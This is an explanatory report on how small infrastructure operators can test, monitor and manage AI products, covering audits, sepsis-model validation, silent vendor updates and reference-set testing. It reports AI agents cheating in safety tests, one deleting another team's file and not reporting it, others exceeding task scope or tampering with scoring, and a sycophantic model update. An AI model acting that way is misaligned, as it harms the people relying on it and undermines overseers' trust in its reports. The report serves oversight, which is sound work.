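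*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI security in critical infrastructure, treats an AI bill of materials, a list of what goes into an AI product, as one of the main defences against compromised suppliers. The review's definition of an AI product's supply chain includes the training data, the model, any later adjustments to it, the documents an assistant searches for answers, the cloud provider and the update channel. One concern in the review is that a single bad component can affect many otherwise unconnected organisations. If the example utility and its neighbours bought advisers from different vendors that all rent the same model, a fault in the model could reach every plant at once, and without a bill of materials nobody at the plants would anticipate it.

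A component list cannot show that the recommended doses are right, and its accuracy depends on the vendor's record-keeping. The three staff could search it for a component by name, but they would need the integrator to judge whether a flaw in one of several hundred libraries matters to the plant. They could instead ask only for the model's name and version and the name of the company that runs it.

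### Inputs, outputs and logs

Researchers say a tester has black-box access when the tester can choose a system's inputs and study its outputs but cannot see inside it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least this much access because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. Black-box tests work on any type of model, are easy to repeat, and can cover cases before they come up in service. The utility could enter readings from last January's flood and see the recommended dose within seconds.

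Small operators often have less access than this. The "pump health" alarm takes its readings straight from the PLCs, so the staff cannot test it with made-up readings that imitate a failing bearing. They can only watch how it responds to the readings the PLCs send. To get black-box access to an embedded feature like this, an operator needs the vendor to provide a way to replay old data or feed in made-up data. The best time to ask for this is before signing the contract.

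Testing a language model takes more than one try per question. Engineers usually build some randomness into these models, as CISA points out, so the same question can produce different answers. An assistant may explain an alarm log correctly one day and get the same log wrong the next.

A decision log covers real operation instead of trials. CISA wants the log to record inputs and outputs and to identify the AI separately from people and other machines. At the example plant, this would show whether the AI adviser or a staff member had set a dose. To show whether the dose was good, staff also have to record a jar test result or the turbidity of the filtered water next to it.

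Some products add a written reason to each recommendation. Staff may find it helpful, but the system generates the reason too, and it may not match the calculation that produced the dose. CISA describes explanation tools as aids for AI developers and considers it an open question whether they are adequate for operational technology.

### The case for looking inside

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testing an AI system from the outside misses too much. Nobody can try every possible input, so testers have to guess which ones matter. They can miss rare failures, including any that someone has planted behind a secret trigger.

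An auditor with white-box access, meaning full access to the model's numbers and calculations, needs less guesswork. They can calculate how a small change to each part of the input would change the output, and use this to search for inputs that make the model fail. They can also retrain the model slightly to check for harmful abilities that it does not normally show.

Casper and colleagues also object that outside testers cannot study a product's parts separately. Suppose the dosing adviser never recommends more than 60 milligrams of alum per litre. The model's own figures may be sensible, or the vendor may have added a filter that cuts off anything higher. If the model regularly produces 500 before the filter, the utility would want to know, because one change to the filter could let those figures through. The results also depend on who picked the test cases. A developer who knows the cases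 in advance can adjust the product to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

Their remedy includes what they call outside-the-box access, which covers training data, methods, code and the developer's own test results. A small operator could use some of this. The example utility's staff could do nothing with the model's weights (the numbers set in training), but they could read a list of the rivers in the training data and see whether any resembled theirs. Casper and colleagues also want audit reports to state how much access the auditors had. If a vendor advertises an independent audit, a buyer can already ask whether the auditors saw anything apart from the product's outputs.

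Some practitioners were unimpressed by the paper. *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by mathbabe, whose company carries out black-box audits, describes it as academics writing about work mostly done outside academia. Thapa and colleagues see a similar gap in AI security research. Researchers often assume a transparent model and a controlled test environment, but infrastructure operators have products they cannot open, plants that run continuously and little time for tests.

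The example utility needs to know whether the adviser performs well enough on this river, within limits that equipment outside the AI enforces, not everything the model might do. If the adviser takes three readings, testing ten values of each gives 1,000 combinations, which a simple script could run in minutes. The staff would not know the correct dose for every combination, but they would notice if the dose fell as the river got muddier or jumped between two nearly identical sets of readings. A vendor would also find it hard to tailor the product to past cases that only the utility holds.

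This reply works only for narrow products. An adviser that uses the last 24 hourly values of each reading has 72 inputs instead of three, and no script could cover their combinations. A general assistant accepts any text. The reply also depends on the river staying within the range the staff have tried and the vendor not changing the product. It seems sound for a simple adviser on a familiar river, with a limit on the alum pump. For a general assistant, or for an AI that takes actions itself, Casper and colleagues' objections still hold.

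### What hospitals learned about a sepsis model

Hospitals provide the best evidence on whether this narrower kind of check works in practice. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Hundreds of US hospitals used it. The model was proprietary, but a hospital could compare its scores with what later happened to the patients.

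Researchers usually summarise the performance of a model like this by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1.

Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three outside studies, with a total cohort of 922,754, and reports a lower figure, 0.65. The results differed between hospitals by far more than chance would explain. Vendor figures are not always this inaccurate. For another Epic model, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital, Epic reported 0.73 and the outside studies averaged 0.70.

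*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites four outside studies, published between 2021 and 2024, that found the original sepsis model had poor accuracy. The paper suggests several possible causes, including the model's use of antibiotics as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model's output partly reflected a suspicion they already had. A doctor or nurse with a list of the model's inputs could have spotted this without any statistics.

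Epic released a revised version in 2022. It replaced a fairly simple formula with a more complex model, addressed earlier criticisms of its method and let each hospital adjust the model using data from its own past patients. The outside studies may have prompted some of these changes, but the timing does not prove it.

Wong and colleagues then tested the revised version at four large US health systems. They followed 227,091 visits and stays, of which 7,401 (3.3%) met the criteria for sepsis. The new model triggered the alerts that staff saw, while the old one kept scoring the same patients in the background. To compare the sites fairly, they set the alert at each one to the score that caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

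| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. Two Epic employees told the researchers in a video call that its performance range was 0.83 to 0.86. That was a fair guide to the average, but not enough for any one hospital to rely on. Michigan needed an alert setting of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer if it had copied Emory's setting of 37.

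Even at the right setting, most alerts were false. Out of 1,000 Michigan patients, about 41 had sepsis. The alert would catch 25 of them and go off for roughly 160 patients without sepsis. Across the four systems, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within the next 12 hours.

The last row of the table reflects Epic's advice to disregard scores from the first hour of care if the patient has not yet had a blood count, because those scores vary too much. The researchers therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before having a blood count. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so an alert that catches 60% of the other cases catches only about 42% of all cases.

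The way a model's scores are counted can affect its reported performance as much as the model itself does. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the revised Epic model in two ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays. The result was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every score separately. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for days has many chances to get a high one. Both figures are valid, but the lower one applies to a doctor looking at a single score. A buyer who saw only "0.86" in a vendor's report would not know to ask which method the vendor had used.

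Even the results from Wong and colleagues may overstate how well the model performs. Staff saw its alerts, and an alert may lead a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that then count as evidence of sepsis. This is less of a worry because the researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch. A bigger gap for small hospitals is that all four systems had adjusted the model to their own patients before using it, so the study doesn't show how it performs at a hospital that uses it unadjusted.

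### What made the check possible

Wong and colleagues found these differences between hospitals using only the model's scores and the patients' records, which supports the view that an operator can learn something important about a model without inspecting it. Citing a 2025 study of US hospitals, they also report that health systems commonly adopt such tools without validating them internally. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original sepsis model.

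A small utility would find the check harder than a hospital would in some respects and easier in others. Hospitals record cultures, antibiotics and signs of organ failure for every patient, so a computer can work out afterwards who had sepsis. The example utility's SCADA system records the turbidity of the filtered water, which shows how well the actual dose worked but not what a different dose would have done. If the adviser recommends 30 milligrams, the staff use 40 and the water comes out clear, they still do not know whether 30 would have been enough. If someone has time to run a jar test, they can find out, probably more directly than hospital records can establish who had sepsis.

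A buyer has far fewer cases that matter than it has readings. A system that records the river every minute collects over half a million readings a year, but most describe ordinary days on which almost any sensible dose would work. The adviser is mainly tested in storms, and there may be only ten in a year. An adviser that fails in one storm out of four would still have about a 6% chance of getting through all ten without a failure, so a clean year is weak evidence that it is safe in storms. The "pump health" alarm is even harder to judge, because a pump that fails once in five years supplies only one case in that time.

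A small rural hospital would be somewhere in between. For example, one with 2,000 admissions a year and the same sepsis rate as the four large systems would see about 66 cases. If its alert caught 60% of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 72%. With that much uncertainty, the hospital could identify a disastrous model but couldn't choose between two decent ones.

Expertise may be the hardest resource for a small operator to find. The study by Wong and colleagues has 16 authors, about five times as many people as run the example plant. An operator can compare the AI's recommendations with jar tests without a statistician, but sometimes needs one to judge how far to trust the comparison.

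### The model underneath

The dosing adviser discussed so far is a small predictive model. Many newer products use a large language model that the vendor rents from another company, and some let it act as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with little supervision. Which model the vendor uses matters a great deal in such products.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which an agent was assigned to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. In this test, cheating also includes tampering with the scoring or reaching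 a goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Rates also vary among one company's models. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs, so a buyer needs to know the exact model and version as well as the company that made it.

CISA suggests asking vendors whether a product can run on the operator's premises without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud. If the product contains a language model, this will often mean an open model, which anyone can download and run. But InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst in Gray Swan's test. A small operator that removes a risky connection might therefore get a less trustworthy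 agent.

None of these scenarios took place in a water plant, so the percentages do not predict how often an agent would cheat there. An assistant that only answers questions has fewer opportunities to take a forbidden shortcut than an agent with access to files and controls. But the tracker is free, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on them. A buyer with no testing staff can look up a model in five minutes and might rule out a bad choice.

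A log of what an AI agent did is much better evidence of whether it followed the rules than the agent's own account. All five models in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went beyond the scope of its task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. It treats its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor it used to review the models' actions may have missed some cases. When the testers asked about the cheating afterwards, less than half of the models' answers acknowledged that it was wrong.

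### What operators know about their vendors' models

A buyer can look up a model only if it knows the model's name, and operators much larger than the example utility have trouble finding that out. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 people at 27 Australian water, energy and communications organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. The study was mainly about staff using AI tools without approval, which people at all but one organisation described as common, but it also covered AI inside products that the organisations had approved.

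One participant complained that vendors "change the model whenever they want" and that there was "no transparency of what model it is at any time". Another said that notices of new AI features could be "embedded in small text" when a product was upgraded. Others said vendors switched features on before anyone had assessed them, which left the operators' security teams trying to catch up. Some participants were also unsure what vendors did with the operators' data and what internal controls the vendors had.

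Some participants were much less worried. They thought that the largest AI companies depended too much on their reputations to mishandle customers' data, and that existing purchasing checks could manage the risk. They may be right about data, but a good reputation for handling data does not show whether a model can read an alarm log correctly. The company with that reputation also may not be the one that chose the model.

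These are individual comments from senior staff, and Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues did not measure how many vendors conceal their models. They also found no major incidents. Only three of the 27 organisations had 100 employees or fewer, while 14 had more than 1,000. If organisations with security teams and purchasing departments cannot find out which model they are using, a utility with three employees is unlikely to do better alone.

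The utility can ask the vendor in one email for the model's name, its version and the company that runs it. If the vendor will not answer, the staff cannot use public test results such as Gray Swan's and have to judge the product entirely by what it does at their own plant. They would then have good reason to limit it to giving advice.

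## Vendor updates and loss of accuracy over time

Suppose the example utility has compared its dosing adviser with jar tests for a year and has come to trust it on most days. Those comparisons show how well that version of the adviser worked in that year's river conditions. The vendor can change the adviser overnight, and river conditions can change without an update.

### Four changes that look alike

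One week the adviser's doses stop matching the jar tests. From the control room, the staff cannot tell which of four things has happened.

The vendor may have installed a new version of the model, or kept the model and changed the software or hardware that runs it, for example by rounding the model's numbers to reduce the computing power needed. It may also have changed the instructions given to the model. For a language model, these are the system prompt, a text the model receives before every question. The nearest equivalent in a small predictive model is a setting such as the cap on the recommended dose.

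The adviser may also have drifted without any change by the vendor. CISA describes drift as a loss of accuracy when a model receives data unlike its training data, and notes that changes to the operator's own process can also affect performance. A wildfire upstream might wash ash into the example river, a new supplier might deliver weaker alum, or the integrator might replace the turbidity meter with one that reads higher. The adviser would still give the same answer to the same readings, but that answer would no longer suit the water.

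A vendor can undo a change it made once someone notices it, but it cannot undo drift. An operator that mistakes drift for a vendor change may spend weeks asking for the old version back, even though that version would perform no better.

### How often hosted models change

The best evidence on silent updates, changes that nobody tells the operator about, concerns language models that companies host and rent out. Customers' software sends questions to these models and receives answers through an application programming interface (API).

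*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chen, Zaharia and Zou found significant shifts in a third of the machine-learning services they tested in 2022. Their better-known 2023 study compared ChatGPT versions that were openly different, so it was not evidence of silent changes. Gao, Liang and Guestrin later designed "model equality testing", which compares the spread of answers from two services to test whether both use the same model. Running that test hourly on one model would cost about $146 a year, compared with $332 for a standard benchmark. That is affordable for one model but expensive for hundreds.

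Chauvin and Le Merrer's team found a much cheaper way to check whether a language model has changed. Before a model picks its next token (a word or part of one), it gives every candidate a probability, and some services report the highest ones. The team sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded the probabilities. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the team compared the averages from one day with those from the next. An hourly check costs about 14 cents a year.

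They ran it on 189 hosted models from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or a little under one per model per year. Of these, 34 were in open models, which buyers might expect to be the most stable because anyone can download a fixed copy. They found none in the 19 OpenAI models.

The changes are "suspected" because no provider confirmed them. Of the four the researchers contacted, two did not reply and two said they could not share details, although one of those, Nebius AI, said it made changes regularly. The count is also a poor measure of quality, because it includes improvements and at least one change that was probably superficial. It leaves out small shifts because the researchers set a high threshold to avoid false alarms.

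Only 23% of the models that researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a popular gateway, reported probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. With the randomness setting at zero, a model usually begins its answer to a given prompt with the same word every time. For a few prompts, two first words have almost exactly the same probability, and the answer alternates between them. Even a tiny change to the model can break this near-tie, so that one of the words stops appearing. A check needs only five such prompts, sent three times each, and hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

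In a live trial on 53 hosted models over 23 days, this method found eight lasting changes. That is a higher rate than in the earlier study, but the two studies used different models and methods, so the difference does not show that silent changes have become more common. One of the eight has a documented explanation. Together AI, a hosting company, reported in its public changelog that on 29 January it began redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. A customer's software could keep requesting the old model by name and receive answers from its replacement.

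Other tests check whether a provider has substituted a cheaper model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose comparing the hosted model with a trusted copy on the tester's own computer. The need for a copy rules out the test for most small operators and for any model that the developer has not released.

The example utility could not run the cheaper checks either, because its dosing adviser is not a language model and a finished product seldom lets the customer send arbitrary prompts or turn off randomness in the output. But a vendor that rents a language model can run these checks for a few dollars a year, so a buyer can reasonably ask whether it does.

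### Faults that got past the vendors' own tests

Vendors have far more ways to test their models than their customers do, and they still release updates that make those models worse. In late April 2025 OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went ahead. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

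OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday. Late on Sunday it edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A customer could have seen three different behaviours within five days. A model that tends to agree is a particular problem for staff who paste alarm logs into an assistant, because its answers are likely to confirm any suspicion that an alarm is false.

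Anthropic had a different kind of failure that summer, in the hardware and software that run its Claude models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that three bugs intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and early September. Users complained, but the problem at first looked like normal variation. According to Chauvin and colleagues, it went undetected for weeks, although at its peak it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load and that "infrastructure bugs alone" were responsible. If so, a customer could have had the right model and version throughout and still received worse answers.

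The third case concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the kind of tool the example utility's integrator might use to rewrite a PLC program. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a decline in quality in March and April 2026 to three changes in the product around the model. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the tool repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in some sessions. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, including a limit of 25 words between steps. When staff later tested that instruction on a broader set of tasks, one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

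Anthropic had tested the short-answer instruction for several weeks without finding a problem, and the bug got through code reviews and automated tests. User complaints revealed all three problems. Anthropic says its API was unaffected, so someone monitoring the model directly, as the academic studies did, would have seen nothing wrong while people using the product got worse results. An operator therefore has to test the product it uses, not just the model inside it.

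Some changes to a model's instructions are not deliberate company policy. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on altered instructions three times on the social network X. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the company blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the third.

### Two failures in conventional software

Software updates caused trouble in infrastructure long before AI. *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008) describes a case at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. On 7 March 2008, an engineer installed an update on a computer on the plant's business network that monitored chemical and diagnostic data from a control system. The update was meant to synchronise the data on the two systems, but when the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system. The safety systems misread the missing data as a drop in the water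 reservoirs that cool the fuel, and the reactor shut down for 48 hours.

The safety systems responded correctly to the missing data, so the plant lost two days of generation but had no accident. The fault came from an office computer that could write to the control system. Nobody had updated the control system itself. The example utility would have the same weakness if its dosing adviser could both read from the SCADA system and write to it. CISA prefers designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI without giving it a lasting way back in. Such a design would probably have prevented the Hatch fault.

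The second failure had a much wider reach. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' Windows computers, and on 19 July 2024 it sent out a routine update to the content the software uses to recognise attacks. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) explains that the software expected 20 input fields but the update supplied 21, so the program tried to read beyond the memory it was supposed to use and the computer crashed. The Hacker News (2024) reports that millions of devices were affected. About 99% of the Windows installations were back online by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

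CrowdStrike already tested new versions of its program and released them in stages, beginning with its own machines. This update was a content update, not a new version of the program, and TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that such updates went through an automated validator instead. Intelligent Tech Channels reports that the company later planned to release content updates in stages too, and to let customers choose when and where to receive them.

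An AI vendor could make the same distinction, testing each new model for weeks but treating an edit to the system prompt as too minor to announce. When the example utility asks how the vendor handles updates, it should ask about everything that can change the output, including instructions, settings and the documents an assistant searches.

### Rerunning a reference set

The most practical way for a small operator to detect a vendor's change is to rerun the AI on a reference set, a fixed collection of past cases with known good answers. The example utility might do this with the dosing adviser as follows (all figures are illustrative).

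The staff start by building cases from their records. Each case pairs one day's readings with the best dose from that day's jar test. A plant that records one jar test a week collects about 200 cases in four years. Because the adviser matters most in storms, the staff include every storm on record. They also decide in advance what counts as a correct recommendation, such as one within 10% of the jar test dose. If they decided afterwards, they could easily talk themselves into accepting a bad result.

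Next they run all 200 cases through the adviser and save the answers as a baseline, along with the date and version number. Typing in 200 cases at two minutes each would take nearly seven hours, so the utility needs a way to load them from a file. After an update, someone runs the same file again and marks each answer as right or wrong.

Before the update the adviser was right on 190 cases, and afterwards it is right on 176. That is a fall from 95% to 88%, but some of it could be luck, since an update that is no worse overall will still gain a few cases and lose a few others. The staff therefore look at how each case changed:

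| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 172 | 18 |
| **Wrong before** | 4 | 6 |

Only the 22 cases that changed are evidence of whether the update helped or hurt, since the other 178 either stayed right (172) or stayed wrong (6). If the update made no difference to overall accuracy, each of the 22 would be as likely to change from right to wrong as from wrong to right, like the toss of a fair coin. The operator can then calculate how often 22 tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4.

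A series of 22 coin tosses has 2²², or 4,194,304, equally likely sequences, of which 1 + 22 + 231 + 1,540 + 7,315 = 9,109 have four heads or fewer. Doubling this to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives 18,218, and dividing by 4,194,304 gives 0.0043. This figure is called the p-value, and the method is the exact McNemar test. If the update had made no overall difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about four times in a thousand, so the adviser has very probably got worse on cases like these. The spreadsheet formula =2*BINOM.DIST(4,22,0.5,TRUE) does the whole calculation.

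The list of the 18 cases that turned wrong may be more useful than the p-value. If 14 of them came from cold, muddy days, the staff can dose by hand in those conditions and use the adviser the rest of the time. They can also see whether it now recommends too much alum, which mostly wastes money, or too little, which could let cloudy water through the filters.

### What a small set misses

A utility that has just begun keeping records might have 30 cases. If the same update affected them at the same rates, about three answers would change from right to wrong, and at most one from wrong to right. A split of 3 to 0 gives a p-value of 0.25, and 3 to 1 gives 0.63. Neither is convincing evidence of a decline, even though the adviser has deteriorated as much as before.

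A result is conventionally called significant when its p-value is below 0.05. If no cases changed from wrong to right, at least six of the 30 would have to change from right to wrong to reach that level, which is a fifth of the set. An update with these effects would produce a significant result about 80% of the time with 200 cases, but only about 3% of the time with 30. The small set is still worth running because it would detect a severe loss of accuracy. If 10 of the 30 cases changed from right to wrong and none changed the other way, the p-value would be 0.002.

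Even 200 cases are too few to reliably detect a small drop in accuracy. A drop of three percentage points, similar to the one Anthropic found from its instruction to keep answers short, would be a net loss of six correct answers. If eight answers changed from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, the p-value would be 0.11. The utility could not tell such an update from a harmless one, though it could still read through the eight new errors.

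### Random answers and repeated tests

A dosing adviser that uses a fixed formula or a small predictive model normally gives the same answer to the same readings, so one different answer to an identical case is enough to show that something has changed. Staff need the p-value only to help judge whether the change is for the worse. They could run five cases every Monday, compare the doses to the last decimal place, and run the full set only if one differs. Cases close to a point where the output jumps are the most sensitive to changes, for much the same reason that tied words are in a language model. This check would take a few minutes a week and catch many silent updates, although five ordinary cases might miss an update that altered the adviser only in storms.

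Language models are harder to test this way because their answers vary randomly. Suppose the 200 cases were old alarm logs with known causes, and chance alone turned five extra answers wrong and five extra right. The score would still fall from 190 to 176, but 23 answers would have become wrong and 9 right, raising the p-value from 0.004 to about 0.02. The random changes do not bias the test, but they make a real decline harder to detect. Asking each question several times and taking the most common answer reduces this problem. Running the set more than once before the update also helps, since an unusually lucky baseline would make every later run look like a decline.

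When an assistant's answers are random, repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. A threshold of 0.05 allows a false alarm in up to one test in 20. If the utility tested an unchanged assistant every month, and the results were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year could be as high as 46%. With weekly tests, it could reach 93%.

One correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. For 12 tests a year, the threshold becomes 0.0042, and the 18-to-4 result, with a p-value of 0.0043, would narrowly miss it. That seems too strict for a water plant, where missing a real decline is worse than spending an afternoon investigating a false one. A more sensible response to a p-value below 0.05 would be to rerun the set and read the failed cases, then ask the vendor what changed if the decline persists.

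### Telling drift from an update

A reference set cannot detect drift. Its cases are old, so an unchanged adviser will still get 190 of them right even when its recommendations are wrong for this month's river water. Staff can detect drift only by comparing recommendations with new jar tests.

Together, the two checks narrow down the cause. If the adviser's answers to the old cases have changed, the product or the computer that runs it has changed. If those answers are the same but the new jar tests disagree with the adviser, the cause is probably at the site, and staff can start by checking the turbidity meter and the latest alum delivery. If both happen at once, staff can use the old cases to tell how much of the loss came with the update.

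The reference set does not show whether the vendor changed the model, the servers or the instructions, and only the vendor can say. But a list of 18 cases in which the adviser's answer changed between March and April is much harder for the vendor to dismiss than a complaint that the adviser seems worse.

### Delaying updates or leaving flaws open

These risks are a reason to refuse updates until someone has tested them, but some updates close security flaws that attackers can exploit while the operator is testing.

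Both risks were in the news in November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), describes a series of failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and US government agencies within about a week. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said the National Security Agency had an outage because some systems did "not come back up" after urgent patching. AI had helped to find the flaws being patched, which were in PHP, a programming language used by many of the world's websites. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them.

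Vendors are releasing far more patches. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. One security executive said that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. Waiting to install a patch has also become more dangerous. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers use language models to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs, which can help them find a way into systems that have not installed the patch.

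A utility with three employees cannot test 1,200 patches, and it does not need to treat them all as equally urgent. According to a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 of the about 100,000 flaws that became public in 2026, or 1.4%. The utility can reasonably start with the flaws on the list of known exploits, although that list will always lag behind actual attacks. It can then check whether anyone can reach the flawed component from outside. If the utility has already taken its PLCs off the internet and put remote access behind a gateway, as CISA advised after the July attacks, it has more time to see whether a patch causes trouble elsewhere.

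Separating security patches from changes to the AI also helps. The operator should install a patch for an exposed gateway quickly. A new dosing model meant to save alum can wait until someone has tested it on the reference set, since the old one will do no more harm in the meantime than it already does. But if the vendor bundles the two in every release, the operator has to accept an untested model to get the patch. Some model updates are themselves security fixes, such as training a model to resist a new attack that bypasses its rules. These fixes matter for an assistant that reads emails from strangers, but hardly at all for an adviser that takes three numbers from the plant's own meters.

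The utility can choose when to install each update. A failed update is a nuisance on a weekday morning, with two people at the plant, a fresh backup and the integrator within reach, but it could be much worse at night. The utility's own patches belong in this routine too, since a Windows update to the control-room computer can disrupt both the SCADA screen and the adviser.

### Pinning, staging, notice and rollback

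Vendors can offer four protections against bad updates, which should be written into the contract. With version pinning, the vendor commits to serving one version until the operator agrees to change. In a staged release, the vendor updates a few customers first and watches for problems. Advance notice gives the operator time to prepare, and rollback restores the previous version if an update goes wrong.

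| | New model version | Change in servers or software | New instructions | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | Prevents it | Usually no help | Helps only if the pin covers instructions | No help |
| Staged release | Limits obvious faults | Limits obvious faults | Limits obvious faults | No help |
| Advance notice | Allows a test first | Only for planned changes | Allows a test first | No help |
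| Rollback | Reverses it | Reverses it once the vendor finds the cause | Reverses it | No help |

Pinning is the strongest protection in theory, but it often covers less than the term suggests. Pinning the model would not have prevented either of Anthropic's failures, because the model did not change. A buyer should ask the vendor to pin the instructions and settings too. When the vendor hosts the model, the buyer also has to trust that the vendor is keeping the pinned version in place, and only rerunning the reference set can provide some evidence of that.

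Staged release works well for faults that anyone would notice. It would probably have confined the crashes from CrowdStrike's faulty update to a small number of computers. It did not stop OpenAI from releasing a flawed update to GPT-4o, because the small group of users who tried it first liked it. A small water utility gains most by asking to be among the last to receive an update. Even then, an AI adviser that recommends slightly too low a dose during storms could pass every stage if the rollout took place in a dry month.

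A utility that has no reference set gains little from two weeks' notice of an update. It can use rollback without predicting what will go wrong, but somebody has to detect the fault first, and OpenAI's own rollback took about a day. If the adviser runs on the utility's own computer, staff can keep the old installer and a backup, and roll back without waiting for the vendor. A small operator that can get only two of the four would probably do best with notice and rollback, because together they let it test an update and reject it, while pinning for years would leave it with a model that nobody maintains.

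None of the four helps with drift, and pinning a version for a long time can make it worse by keeping a model that no longer fits the river. CISA advises operators to keep refining their models with new data from the plant, which conflicts with pinning. An operator can do both if the vendor retrains the adviser at agreed times, perhaps once a year, and staff treat each retrained model as a new version and run the reference set before accepting it.

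Until then, the operator needs a threshold for going back to working without the adviser, as CISA recommends. The example utility might return to its dosing table whenever three of the last five jar tests differ from the adviser's dose by more than 10%. After a wildfire or a change of alum, the staff should also start a second reference set from new jar tests, because retraining the model to fit the new conditions could itself make it do worse on the old cases.

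## Dependence on a single vendor

Suppose the example utility sends its vendor the 18 cases that the dosing adviser got right before an update and wrong after it. The vendor replies that it will look at them for next year's release. The vendor would have a reason to act sooner if the utility could switch to another product in a few weeks at little cost, but it can wait if switching would cost the utility more than keeping the faulty product.

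A customer is locked in when leaving a vendor would cost so much that the customer cannot credibly threaten to do it. Lock-in weakens oversight even where the operator's tests work well, because staff can correctly judge that what their AI does is wrong and still have little power to get it fixed.

### How lock-in builds up

Lock-in mostly builds up through small conveniences. The adviser stores four years of readings, doses and staff notes in the vendor's own file format, which other programs cannot open. It receives readings through a connection the vendor designed, so the integrator would have to build a new one for any replacement. CISA lists proprietary formats and protocols among the difficulties of adding AI to a plant, and they make removing it just as difficult.

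Arrangements outside the software can also tie the plant to its vendor. The maker of the alum pump might honour its warranty only while an approved product sets the dose. The state regulator might have approved a treatment process that names this adviser, so switching to another would require a new application. The vendor also logs in remotely to maintain the adviser, and after a few years its engineers may know the settings better than anyone at the plant.

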